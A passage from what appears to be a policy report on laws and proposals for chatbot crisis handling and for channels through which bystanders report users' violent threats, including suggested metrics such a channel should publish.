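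American states have concentrated on what the chatbot does during a crisis. Under California's AB 1988, as amended in April 2026, a companion chatbot would pause after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours and direct the user to the 988 crisis line, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The term includes statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm other people, according to the California State Assembly. The original version set the pause at 20 minutes and required companies to log these events and report them to the state each year from 2028, according to BillTrack50. A pause might calm an angry user, but it would not alert anyone who knows the user to the threat. Colorado has enacted a narrower law that requires a protocol covering suicide and self-harm, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational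 Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*.

The EU's rules come closest to linking the two kinds of help. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The act imposes no general duty to monitor, as Sekwenz and colleagues note, but a bystander's report could make the company aware. It isn't settled how far Article 18 covers private chatbot conversations.

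Some people want companies to have a stricter duty to report. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, would require them to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a transaction may be linked to a crime. He thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. Zadig replies that companies might then become agents of the government, which could turn their investigations into unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports could overwhelm the police.

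Lior prefers a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on the one for therapists. Twenty-nine American states impose such a duty on therapists, and another 17 permit them to warn. Lior accepts that violence is hard to predict and that false alarms would probably be common. A broad duty could also tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn of a threat, though she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence. A company that had received a detailed warning from a bystander couldn't easily claim that it didn't know.

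New York University's Center on Tech Policy suggests requiring chatbot companies to publish and follow a policy for escalating threats of violence, but not to monitor every conversation, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends an accessible way for users to report harmful answers, deadlines for responding and human review of high-risk complaints. Extending these rules to reports about another person's conduct would be a small change to the text of a law and would require no extra scanning of private chats, but it would still require trained staff to read the reports.

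### What a channel should publish

A channel that publishes only the number of reports it receives tells the public almost nothing about its value. It should also say how many of them concerned people whom automated detection had already flagged. The table gives invented figures for a year in which a provider could match 400 reports to an account:

| | Real danger | No danger, or staff couldn't tell | Total |
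|---|---|---|---|
| Software had already flagged the user | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Software had not flagged the user | 20 | 320 − 20 = 300 | 320 |
| Total | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The 20 dangerous users whom software had missed are the clearest measure of what the channel added. The 30 reports about dangerous users whom software had already flagged may have helped too, if they gave reviewers context that the chats lacked. Staff could also use the figures to decide which reports to read first, since 38% of the reports about already flagged users here involved a real danger, compared with 6% of the rest. Publishing the overlap would also let researchers attempt a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of dangerous users, provided the provider gave its total number of confirmed flags.

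Staff should record how each case was detected when they open it. If they fill this in later, they may credit whichever route looks best. They should also note the date of the earliest flag or report, and whether a flag led to a report or the reverse.

A channel should measure time to action from when a report arrives until someone contacts the reported person, warns the target or closes the account. Safe2Tell's figure of 1.7 minutes covers only the time analysts take to pass a report on. A median can also hide the worst delays. If staff act on nine reports within ten minutes and on a tenth after four days, the median is still no more than ten minutes, so a channel should also publish how long the slowest 10% of reports took.

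The channel should record what happened to the reported person as well as what the channel did. Useful categories include counselling, a school or workplace measure, a closed account, an arrest, and no action. Staff should check again after about six months, because a case that first looked harmless may look different by then. For false alarms, the channel should separate malicious reports from honest mistakes, and both from reports that staff couldn't resolve. It should count false alarms among all incoming reports and again among the cases it sent to the police, since a police visit hurts a harmless person far more than a reviewer reading the report does. Small channels would need to combine several years of figures so that nobody could recognise a case.

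Bill C-34 would provide some of these figures by requiring chatbot companies to publish how many flags they received, how they sorted them, what they did and how many times they notified the police. Social media companies, but not chatbot companies, would also have to disclose how long they took to act on flags. Neither kind of company would have to disclose whether a person or a system first noticed the cases that went to the police.
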